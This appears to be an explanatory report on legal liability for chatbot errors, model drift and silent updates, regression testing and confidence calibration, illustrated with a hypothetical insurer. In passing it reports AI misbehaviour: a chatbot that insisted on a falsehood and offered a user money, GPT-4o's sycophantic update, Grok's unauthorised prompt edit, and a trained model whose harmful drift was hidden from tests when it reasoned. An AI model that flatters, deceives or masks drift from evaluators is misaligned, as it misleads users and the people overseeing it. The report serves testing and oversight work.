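The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. The company can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. The court did not decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that the ruling is consistent with the one against Air Canada. In both cases the judges treated a chatbot's answer like any other statement on the company's website.

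Google both provides the model and uses it. German law has traditionally been lenient with search engines. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that an operator that merely lists other people's pages has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to apply this rule to AI Overviews because they make new statements in their own words. Google replied that the links show the sources and that users know they must check the information. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not release whoever made it from liability. It added that the lenient rule would often leave the victim with nobody to sue, since the linked websites had never made the false claim.

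Other German courts have ruled similarly. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* summarises a preliminary injunction from September 2025 against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, over a false statement Grok's account posted about a German association. Higher courts may still decide differently. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the Hamm ruling as not final in June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice permitted.

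In June 2025 a chatbot's answer described a university campus that did not exist, and its later replies repeated the claim after the user objected. When he presented proof, a reply offered him 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the provider there for nearly 10,000 yuan, Sixth Tone reports. The court dismissed the claim around the start of 2026, and neither side appealed.

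The court held that an AI system is not a legal person, so its promise did not bind the company. It also classified the chatbot as a service. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that strict liability under China's product law therefore doesn't apply, and that a provider is liable only if it was at fault. Song and Wang report that the company met its duty of care by warning users that answers might be inaccurate and by using the accuracy measures common in the industry. Cai adds in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that the user had shown no actual harm.

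The German and Chinese results conflict less than they appear to. The German claimants mainly wanted the false statements to stop, and under the rules the Munich court applied, a court can order that without finding fault. The Chinese user wanted compensation, which did require fault. The courts do seem to differ over how much users can be expected to know. In Hangzhou the warnings helped the provider, whereas the Hamm court would not assume that consumers treat a chatbot's answers with caution. The Munich court noted that nothing in the overview indicated it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have mattered there too.

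In the United States, judges have mostly penalised the lawyers who signed the filings rather than the companies that made the models. OpenAI was the defendant in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Cai recounts that the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reader in Riehl's position, who had seen warnings about errors and soon learned the answer was false, could not reasonably have taken it as fact. The court also found that Walters had failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

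In these rulings, the courts were more lenient towards a provider whose user had seen a warning and could check the answer than towards an organisation that presented answers to the public as its own. A home insurer that sends out a refusal letter written by a model is in a position closer to Aesthetify's than to OpenAI's, so blaming the model would probably do little to help it against its own customer. None of these cases decided whether the insurer could then recover the money from the model's provider. The outside firm that built Aesthetify's chatbot, for instance, was not a defendant.

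### What incident counts leave out

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's database listed 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. It showed 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to that date. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and considers the total small.

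Part of the decline may come from a delay in collecting cases. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May, so it gained 879 in about six months. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of the cases counted for 2026 date from those months. The rest would be older decisions that Charlotin found late, and the figures for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

Even if incidents have really declined, the error rate is unknown, because nobody knows how many court filings are written with AI. Use appears to be rising. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more filings now involve AI and fewer contain invented cases, the rate has fallen, but a count of incidents is not enough to calculate by how much. A count also doesn't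 show whether the kind of error has changed. A misdescribed real case, like those in the subcommittee chairman's brief, is harder to notice than an invented one.

With some exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore omits false citations that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up, which are the ones most likely to have influenced a ruling. Its figures are most complete for the US, where court records are easier to obtain, so it cannot show that American lawyers make more of these errors than others.

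Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classifies 64 of 100 British entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18 as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes errors more often. People who represent themselves may use AI more often, check it less, or attract closer scrutiny from judges.

Incident lists can also include too much. Lee's 100 entries contain suspected and disputed incidents along with confirmed ones. According to a report in Newsroom America, another tracker listed a court case as an AI failure even though the lawyer denied using AI for the passage and the court did not establish that he had.

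Law dominates these lists partly because its errors are easy to find. Willy Seyama, the founder of a South African AI company developing a verification tool, told Malinga that 14 of the 29 major hallucination cases he identified for 2025 were in the legal sector. Seyama believes that many organisations in other sectors keep their incidents quiet. The opposing side in a court case has a motive to look up every citation, whereas a customer who receives an insurer's refusal letter may never see the plumber's report that contradicts it. Of the hypothetical insurer's 40 wrong decisions a week, a public list would include only the few that ended in a published dispute.

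Researchers can estimate error rates better by checking a whole collection than by checking only the items that drew complaints. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. That is about 0.13% of all the references audited, but the share for 2025 alone must be higher because the 111 million include references from earlier years. Preprint moderators and journal checks caught only a fraction of these errors. The audit gives a rate per reference, not per use of a model, since many researchers will have written their references without one.

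Controlled tests count every use. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those rates depend on the questions and tools the researchers chose, and they measure false answers before any lawyer has had the chance to reject them.

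## What changes when the prompt or the model changes?

An error rate is measured on one combination of prompt, model and software. If the home insurer edits its prompt, or the provider changes the model, the insurer's 8% error rate is for a system no longer in use. Drift can also shift the confidence scores, so that the same 0.90 threshold lets different claims through.

### Where drift comes from

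The insurer controls its own prompt, but it can't easily foresee what an edit will do, because a new instruction may change how the model applies the old ones. Even a company that builds models can misjudge this. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to make the output less wordy. Anthropic reports that the instruction, combined with other prompt changes, made the tool write worse code, and that it removed the instruction on 20 April. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from prompt changes. An insurer that asks for shorter refusal letters could have a similar problem if the model also compares the plumber's report with the policy less thoroughly.

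A new model version can change far more, because all the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) may differ. The insurer can usually choose when to switch, until the provider retires the old version. Abraham and Bucknall found that the retirement date can depend on where a customer buys access. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September.

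A silent update is an undisclosed change to a deployed model or its surrounding software that alters behaviour. It need not change the weights. Abraham and Bucknall include changes to system prompts, safety filters, retrieval, tools and how much computing a model may use per answer. A documented change, such as any of DeepSeek's ten releases under the name deepseek-chat, is not silent, though a customer may still miss it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

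Drift can also come from the hardware and software a provider uses to run a model. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and money, and the rounding can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely. The same open model can therefore behave slightly differently from one provider to another. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of gpt-oss-120b, which the hosting company Together AI runs in a disclosed low-precision format and its competitor Groq runs at an undisclosed precision.

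Routing can go wrong without anyone intending a change. On 5 August 2025, some requests for Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer inputs. The share was 0.8% at first, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, which raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Two other faults overlapped with this one: misconfigured servers corrupted some output, and a compiler bug affected the model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025). Users on different platforms saw different symptoms, so their complaints did not point to a single cause. At a rate of 0.8%, a similar routing error would affect about eight of the insurer's 1,000 weekly claims.

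Providers also adjust how long a model reasons before it answers. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from "high" to "medium" to reduce delays, after internal tests found only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained, and Anthropic restored the old setting on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The change did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. An insurer using the API would therefore have noticed nothing, though its programmers might have complained about the same model in Claude Code.

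The reasoning setting can even determine whether a test finds drift. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment that trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on different mixes of correct and subtly harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to test questions looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator that tests with reasoning on and later switches it off to save money could therefore release a model whose drift the test missed. The experiment induced the drift deliberately, so it doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause similar drift.

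### Why a higher average can hide new errors

A regression is a case that the old version of a system got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the insurer's previous model decided 90% of claims correctly and its replacement decides 92% correctly. If both versions process the same 1,000 claims, the results might look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
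| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 70 errors and makes 50 new ones. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but 120 outcomes change, and 50 customers get a wrong decision where the old version would have given them a right one. The two accuracy figures reveal only a difference:

change in accuracy = share newly right − share newly wrong

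If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, regressions could make up anywhere from 0% to 8% of all claims. The new version can correct at most the 10% of claims that the old version got wrong, so with a net gain of 2 points, regressions can't exceed 8%. To find the actual share, the insurer has to compare the two versions claim by claim.

Regressions can also cluster. If all 50 are refusals of burst-pipe claims, the new version is worse than the old one for those customers, even if it is better for everyone else. Handlers may be slow to notice because they have learned to look for errors where the old version tended to fail.

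### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known measurement of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that are now long out of date. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American repeated these figures for a wide audience in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

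All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a further test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. The critics concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that it had always been poor at identifying primes.

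Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's March score is much higher here than in the critics' test, partly because the composites were easier to recognise. The critics had removed every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. If the March version still got about 97.6% of the primes right, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites to score 84.0% overall, which is roughly what a model would achieve by spotting the easy composites and calling almost every other number prime.

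Much of the decline came from GPT-4 no longer following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. In March it followed the instruction, in answers that averaged 638 characters, but in June it usually answered only yes or no. When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, accuracy fell only from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June. This fits the critics' view that later training changed the model's behaviour more than its abilities. The critics add that this distinction does little to help a company whose product depends on the old behaviour.

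Similarly, the share of GPT-4's computer programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) recount in *Test Before You Deploy*. The June version had started to add text around the code, and Chen and colleagues had not checked whether the code itself was correct. A correct verdict in the wrong format could still stop a claim if the insurer's software can't read it. Chishti and colleagues say the fall occurred without any version change, but Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that customers could choose between, so the result is evidence about new versions rather than silent updates.

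In the study's other mathematics test, average accuracy rose even though some answers went from right to wrong. The task was to count the "happy numbers" (whole numbers defined by a simple calculation on their digits) in a given interval. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, but 77.2% of its answers changed, so at most 22.8% can have been right both times. The answers to at least 7.8% of the questions must therefore have gone from right to wrong, about a quarter of those the March version had answered correctly. Random variation may account for some of these changes.

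### Can anyone predict which cases regress?

If the insurer knew which claims the old version got right but a new version was likely to get wrong, it could send those claims to a handler and automate the rest. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) looked for a warning sign of these new errors in six pairs of old and new versions of small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In one example, the old version of Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, and the new version chose the howler monkey.

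Sheng and Lu set one pair of models aside as a special case because the new model was so much stronger than the old one. In the other five pairs, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but every update also caused regressions. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems Sheng and Lu could compare. The new versions failed 10 to 17 of these, or at least 8% in every pair.

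The candidate warning signs included each version's confidence and several measures of how much the two disagreed. One of these, likelihood drift, measures how much more probable the new version's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Sheng and Lu scored each sign by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen regression as riskier than a randomly chosen case that did not regress, so a score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

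The new version's low confidence worked best as a sign on multiple-choice questions. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro it scored 0.82 to 0.85 in the five main pairs, but only among questions the old version had answered correctly, and an operator handling live cases doesn't know which those are. Across all questions it scored only 0.59 to 0.63, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. Likelihood drift was more often useful for programming, but its score across all HumanEval problems ranged from 0.76 for one Qwen update to 0.52 for an update of Google's Gemma. Combining signs rarely beat using the best single one.

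Regressions are not always cases that were hard for the old version. As a predictor of regressions, the old version's low confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, close to chance.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old version. In one programming test, this caught 29.4% of the regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In two other highlighted cases, it caught a similar or larger share but produced no clear net gain, because it also discarded answers that only the new version got right. They chose the signs after seeing the results, so a real operator would probably do worse.

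The insurer's choice between paying and refusing a claim looks more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing a program, which suggests that confidence would be the better warning sign. But the evidence for that is indirect. Sheng and Lu did not test models that reason before answering, and several of their measures need access to a model's internal workings that commercial providers don't give.

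### What companies have said about their own incidents

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

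The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, as reasons to block a release. Until then it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

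A sycophantic model could also affect claims. If a handler writes "this looks like a slow leak to me, do you agree?", a model trained to please is more likely to agree.

xAI's incidents with its chatbot Grok began with instructions rather than training. On 14 May 2025, according to a company statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone changed Grok's prompt on the social network X without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. For several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in reply to unrelated questions, one of them about a baseball player's statistics. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit had got around xAI's review process. The company promised stricter review, a monitoring team on duty around the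 clock and publication of its system prompts.

Less than two months later, Grok malfunctioned again. xAI said a software update on 7 July had unexpectedly added outdated instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. A review of prompt edits might not have caught the problem, because the instructions arrived through other code. xAI had also recently edited the prompt on purpose. Fortune (2025) describes new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well supported. Outsiders cannot determine how much each change contributed.

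In the 2026 Claude Code incident, users noticed the decline before Anthropic could confirm it. The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the faults. According to InfoQ, many employees were using different builds from the public one. Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 saved sessions and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her findings, but the reported symptoms largely match it. Laurenzo could make the comparison because she had kept detailed logs from before the change.

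None of these accounts identifies a claim, diagnosis, ruling or official decision that went wrong because of drift. They describe worse code, flattery and offensive posts. This is only weak evidence that drift has not caused bad decisions, because they would be hard to recognise. To prove that drift caused a claim to be wrongly refused, someone would have to run the same claim through the old version, which the provider may have retired.

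In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 publicly documented AI failures and judged 53% of them to be silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj lists unannounced provider updates as one type of failure. The 53% is not a rate for language models, because Bajaj defines AI failures broadly enough to include the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, and the collection cannot include failures that nobody discovered.

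### What customers can verify

A careful customer would want to know which model version it is using and whether the provider tested that version. Abraham and Bucknall examined how far public information answers these questions. Their Silent Updates Scorecard uses 29 questions to assess nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

| What the provider does | Providers |
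|---|---|
| Offers versioned model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Documents identifiers that fix an application to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a central list of the snapshots behind its general names | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot used in its safety evaluation | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call identifiers such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not specify which snapshot produced its results. Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated. Even with a named snapshot, customers have to trust the identifier returned with each answer, because they have no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it match those in the evaluation.

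The zero in the last row measures what outsiders can check, so it is not evidence that any provider serves a different model from the one it tested. One person scored all the providers. A co-author later audited the evidence, but nobody independently scored the providers a second time.

Eight of the nine providers publish release notes, mostly to announce new models and prices, but at most four document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. Of seven companies that host other developers' models, only Together AI discloses quantization for individual models. Another host, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so customers can later confirm that they are getting exactly the version they tested. Better verification is therefore technically possible, at least for open models.

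The insurer can avoid switching to a new model without noticing by calling a dated snapshot instead of a general model name. This does not prevent faults in how the provider runs the model, and the insurer will still have to switch when the provider retires the snapshot.

### Testing a change before release

A reference set is a fixed collection of cases with known right answers that an operator reruns after every change. The insurer could build one from closed claims on which experienced handlers agree. *AI Assurance* recommends keeping every version of a prompt on record and retesting the prompt whenever the model changes, because an edit that improves results on most cases can worsen them on others.

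To test a new version, the insurer first runs the old one twice on the same claims. *A Calibrated Instrument* calls this a null test. Any difference between the two runs is ordinary variation. The insurer then runs the new version and calculates the share of outcomes that changed. The 12% in the insurer's table would be well above the 2.8% and 7.0% that Chen and colleagues measured for unchanged models. A handler can then read the claims that only the new version got wrong to see what they have in common.

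Small reference sets miss a lot. Suppose an edit causes regressions in 1% of all claims, which means ten newly wrong answers in a week of 1,000. The chance that a random set of 200 claims contains none of them is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The test would miss the problem entirely about 13% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 claims, and to 1% takes 459.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they count a single newly wrong claim as a detection. A set of 200 would contain two such claims on average. If the model changes 2.8% of its answers at random, its answers on five or six claims will differ between runs even when the prompt and model stay the same, and two more would be hard to notice. Running each claim several times helps separate a lasting change from a random one.

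A set of 200 claims also provides little evidence of whether a new version is better overall. In the example above, the new version would correct about 14 errors and introduce about 10, a gain of two percentage points with a standard error of 2.4 points. The insurer would need about 1,200 claims before a gain of that size reached two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out chance.

Errors on rare types of claim are even harder to detect. If only ten of the 200 claims involve burst pipes, and a new version wrongly refuses one burst-pipe claim in ten, there is a 35% chance that the set will not reveal the problem. An average over all claims may also hide it. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument*, the overall score across seven types of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. The insurer therefore needs enough cases of each type that matters,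 even if that makes some types more common in the set than in an ordinary week.

With a release gate, operators use the test results to decide whether to release a change. Chishti and colleagues propose that operators write down what a system must do, group test cases by risk and hold back any change that fails in one of the groups. Their example is a programming assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format all its structured output correctly and commit no security violations. The insurer might require that every answer contain a readable verdict and that the change cause no new refusals of burst-pipe claims in the test set. Even if a new version makes no serious error in 200 random cases, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

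Chishti and colleagues tested their method by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 programming prompts and running each three to five times. Results for database and login tasks stayed stable across versions, but structured output often broke. One model wrapped its output in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript where the task required Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change in how the model was served, but with so few runs it could just as well be random variation. They admit setting their pass marks by intuition. The trial is also too small to establish how many harmful updates a gate would stop.

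A gate works only on changes the insurer can hold back, such as its own prompt edits and planned upgrades. A silent update takes effect before the insurer can test it. If the insurer runs its reference set every Monday, a silent update on Tuesday can affect almost a week of claims before the next test. Once the insurer detects a problem, it can switch to another model or send all claims to handlers until it finds the cause.

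### Watching for silent updates

Running a large reference set every hour would be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a much cheaper alarm that looks at token probabilities rather than answers. Their software sends the model a single letter, "x", and asks for one token in return. Some providers also report the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, so the software averages them over a number of requests and compares the averages from two periods:

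S = (1/n) · Σ |ā₁ − ā₂|

Here n is the number of tokens, and ā₁ and ā₂ are a token's average log probabilities in the two periods. If a token's average falls from −1.0 to −1.3, its probability drops from about 37% to 27%, and the token adds 0.3 to the sum. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the software shuffles the measurements between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

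Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. It could detect a single step of additional training. Across all the alterations, it distinguished changed models from originals better than two existing methods. Checking one model every hour would cost an estimated 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the other two methods.

They then checked 189 commercial endpoints (each a model offered by a particular provider) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, at seven of the ten providers. All but three involved open models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints but flagged one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud.

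No provider confirmed a specific change, so there is no ground truth for these results. Chauvin and colleagues asked several of them about changes they had suspected earlier. Two did not reply and two declined to share details, though one of those, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly. To avoid false alarms, the researchers also set a much stricter rule for the commercial endpoints than for their laboratory tests. They ignored any shift with S of 1.0 or less. At 1.0, token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The absence of alarms at OpenAI therefore does not rule out smaller changes.

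Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, reported log probabilities. The method also cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. One alarm probably came from a superficial change in how a provider converted tokens to text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. An insurer could use such an alarm to decide when to rerun its reference set, which measures whether decisions have changed.

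Hourly checks would probably miss a fault that affects few requests. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing error, 24 checks a day would hit the fault about once every five days, and the daily average would hardly change.

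## What does a confidence score measure?

The refusal of the burst-pipe claim had a confidence score of 0.94, but an operator can't tell from that number alone how likely the refusal was to be right. The usual ways of producing a score don't measure correctness directly, so the operator has to compare scores with known results.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can match a model's average accuracy and still be useless for setting a threshold. The insurer's model gets 92% of claims right. If it gave every claim a score of 0.92, the score would be perfectly calibrated. But a threshold of 0.90 would let through all 1,000 claims, including the 80 errors, and a threshold of 0.95 would send every claim to the handlers. A threshold is useful only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, which is called discrimination.

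Scores can also discriminate without being calibrated. If software halved each of the insurer's real scores, the new scores would be far too low, but a threshold of 0.45 would select the same 800 claims as 0.90 does now.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the answers into bands by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The insurer's week might look like this:

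| Score | Claims | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | 800 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

ECE = 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.035

The scores are therefore off by 3.5 percentage points on average. They are slightly too low in the top band and too high in the other two.

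A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is much too high on some questions and too low on others, because the errors can cancel out. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested Laya, a small model that picks an option from a list, on 1,065 synthetic questions. The overall ECE was 0.073. On questions with 12 options, Laya's average confidence was 94.7%, but only 72.2% of its answers were right. On questions with three to five options, its average confidence was 63.3%, and 68.7% of its answers were right. When Khan and Misri calculated the ECE separately for each type of question, the average was 0.143. Applying one correction to all questions raised the overall ECE to 0.173, because the two groups needed opposite corrections. The insurer could have the same problem if its scores were too high for burst pipes and too low for roofs.

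Small samples also distort expected calibration error (ECE). In Khan and Misri's simulations, even a perfectly calibrated score could reach an ECE of 0.20 by chance on 25 questions, compared with about 0.05 on 681.

Researchers mostly measure discrimination with the AUROC, which Sheng and Lu also used to rate their warning signs of regressions. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so a confidence score that never varies has an AUROC of 0.5.

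Laya returns two confidence scores with each answer: the probability of the chosen option, and a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are across all the options. The first was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.072 compared with 0.307, but the two ranked answers almost equally well. An operator could use either score, but would need a different threshold for each.

A model can also attempt the right share of problems but make poor choices about which ones. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes models that decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems, very close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

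### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers included at each possible threshold, called the selective risk, against the share of answers included, called the coverage. To draw it, an analyst ranks the answers from the highest score to the lowest and recalculates the error rate as each answer is added. In the insurer's table, the error rate is 2.5% at 80% coverage, 4.4% at 90% and 8% when the system handles every claim.

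A score that ranked claims at random would give a flat line at an 8% error rate, while a perfect score would keep the error rate at zero up to 92% coverage. Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve, and only a better score or a better model can lower the curve. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better.

The benefit of withholding the least confident fifth of cases varies widely. In *PolyRoute*, Khan and K S (2026) tested small models that send customer messages to one of three departments, using 322 synthetic messages in 12 languages. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

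| Model | Right, all answers | Right, most confident 80% | Share of errors in the withheld fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| English model | 61.2% | 67.3% | about 33% |
| Multilingual model | 77.3% | 83.3% | about 41% |
| Multilingual model with extra training on the task | 96.6% | 98.8% | about 73% |

A randomly chosen fifth would contain about 20% of the errors. In the invented week, the least confident fifth contains 75% of them, so the insurer's confidence score is about as good as the best model's here.

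The best model made 11 errors, 6 of them with a confidence of at least 0.9. The English model made 125 errors, none with a confidence that high. A more accurate model can therefore be more confident in the errors it makes, and a threshold of 0.90 would miss most of the best model's errors.

### Where the scores come from

The main scores differ in what they cost and in how much access to the model they need.

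| Score | Extra cost per answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens or a second request | Text only |
| P(True), the model's probability that its answer is true | One more pass over the question and answer | Token probabilities |
| Agreement | One full answer for each repeat | Text only |
| Second model | At least one request to another model | Text only |
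| Internal probe | Almost none, after training on labelled cases | The model's internal values |

A confidence score can be based on token probabilities. If the verdict is a single word, software can read off the probabilities of "pay" and "refuse". For a longer answer, it can take the average or minimum log probability of the tokens. Either way, the score measures how predictable the words are, so a true statement can score low just because the model could have phrased it in many ways.

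The meaning of the score may even reverse when a model reasons before it answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. In the eight-billion-parameter model, right answers tended to have higher token probabilities than wrong ones when reasoning was off, and lower ones when it was on. This may be because the reasoning makes the verdict predictable. Once a model has written that the pipe leaked slowly, "refuse" is the likely next word, whether or not the pipe did leak slowly.

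Token probabilities take little compute to produce, so a system can use them to choose which cases should get more. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a probability for each option without writing any text. On Gemma-4-31B, this cut the median response time from 7.38 seconds to 0.04. When the top two options had similar probabilities, their system passed the case to a model that reasoned step by step. In development tests, this recovered a median of 92% of the accuracy that reasoning adds, while generating 27% to 58% as many tokens.

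**Stated confidence and P(True).** A model can state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". This works with any provider, but the numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked gpt-4.1-mini to rate its confidence on 50 competition mathematics problems. Software could read the rating for only 3 problems, and those ratings averaged 0.92, although the model got most of the problems wrong. Training can improve stated confidence, as it did for Wu and colleagues' small Qwen model.

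P(True) is the probability a model assigns to the reply "true" when, in a second request, it is shown the question and its own answer and asked whether the answer is true. This score usually can't be used as the probability that the answer is true until someone has adjusted it on labelled cases.

To measure **agreement**, software runs the model on the same claim several times at a temperature above zero and calculates the share of runs that match the answer. If eight of ten runs refuse the claim, the score for refusal is 0.8. Verdicts and amounts are simple to compare, but written reasons are harder because two can mean the same thing in entirely different words.

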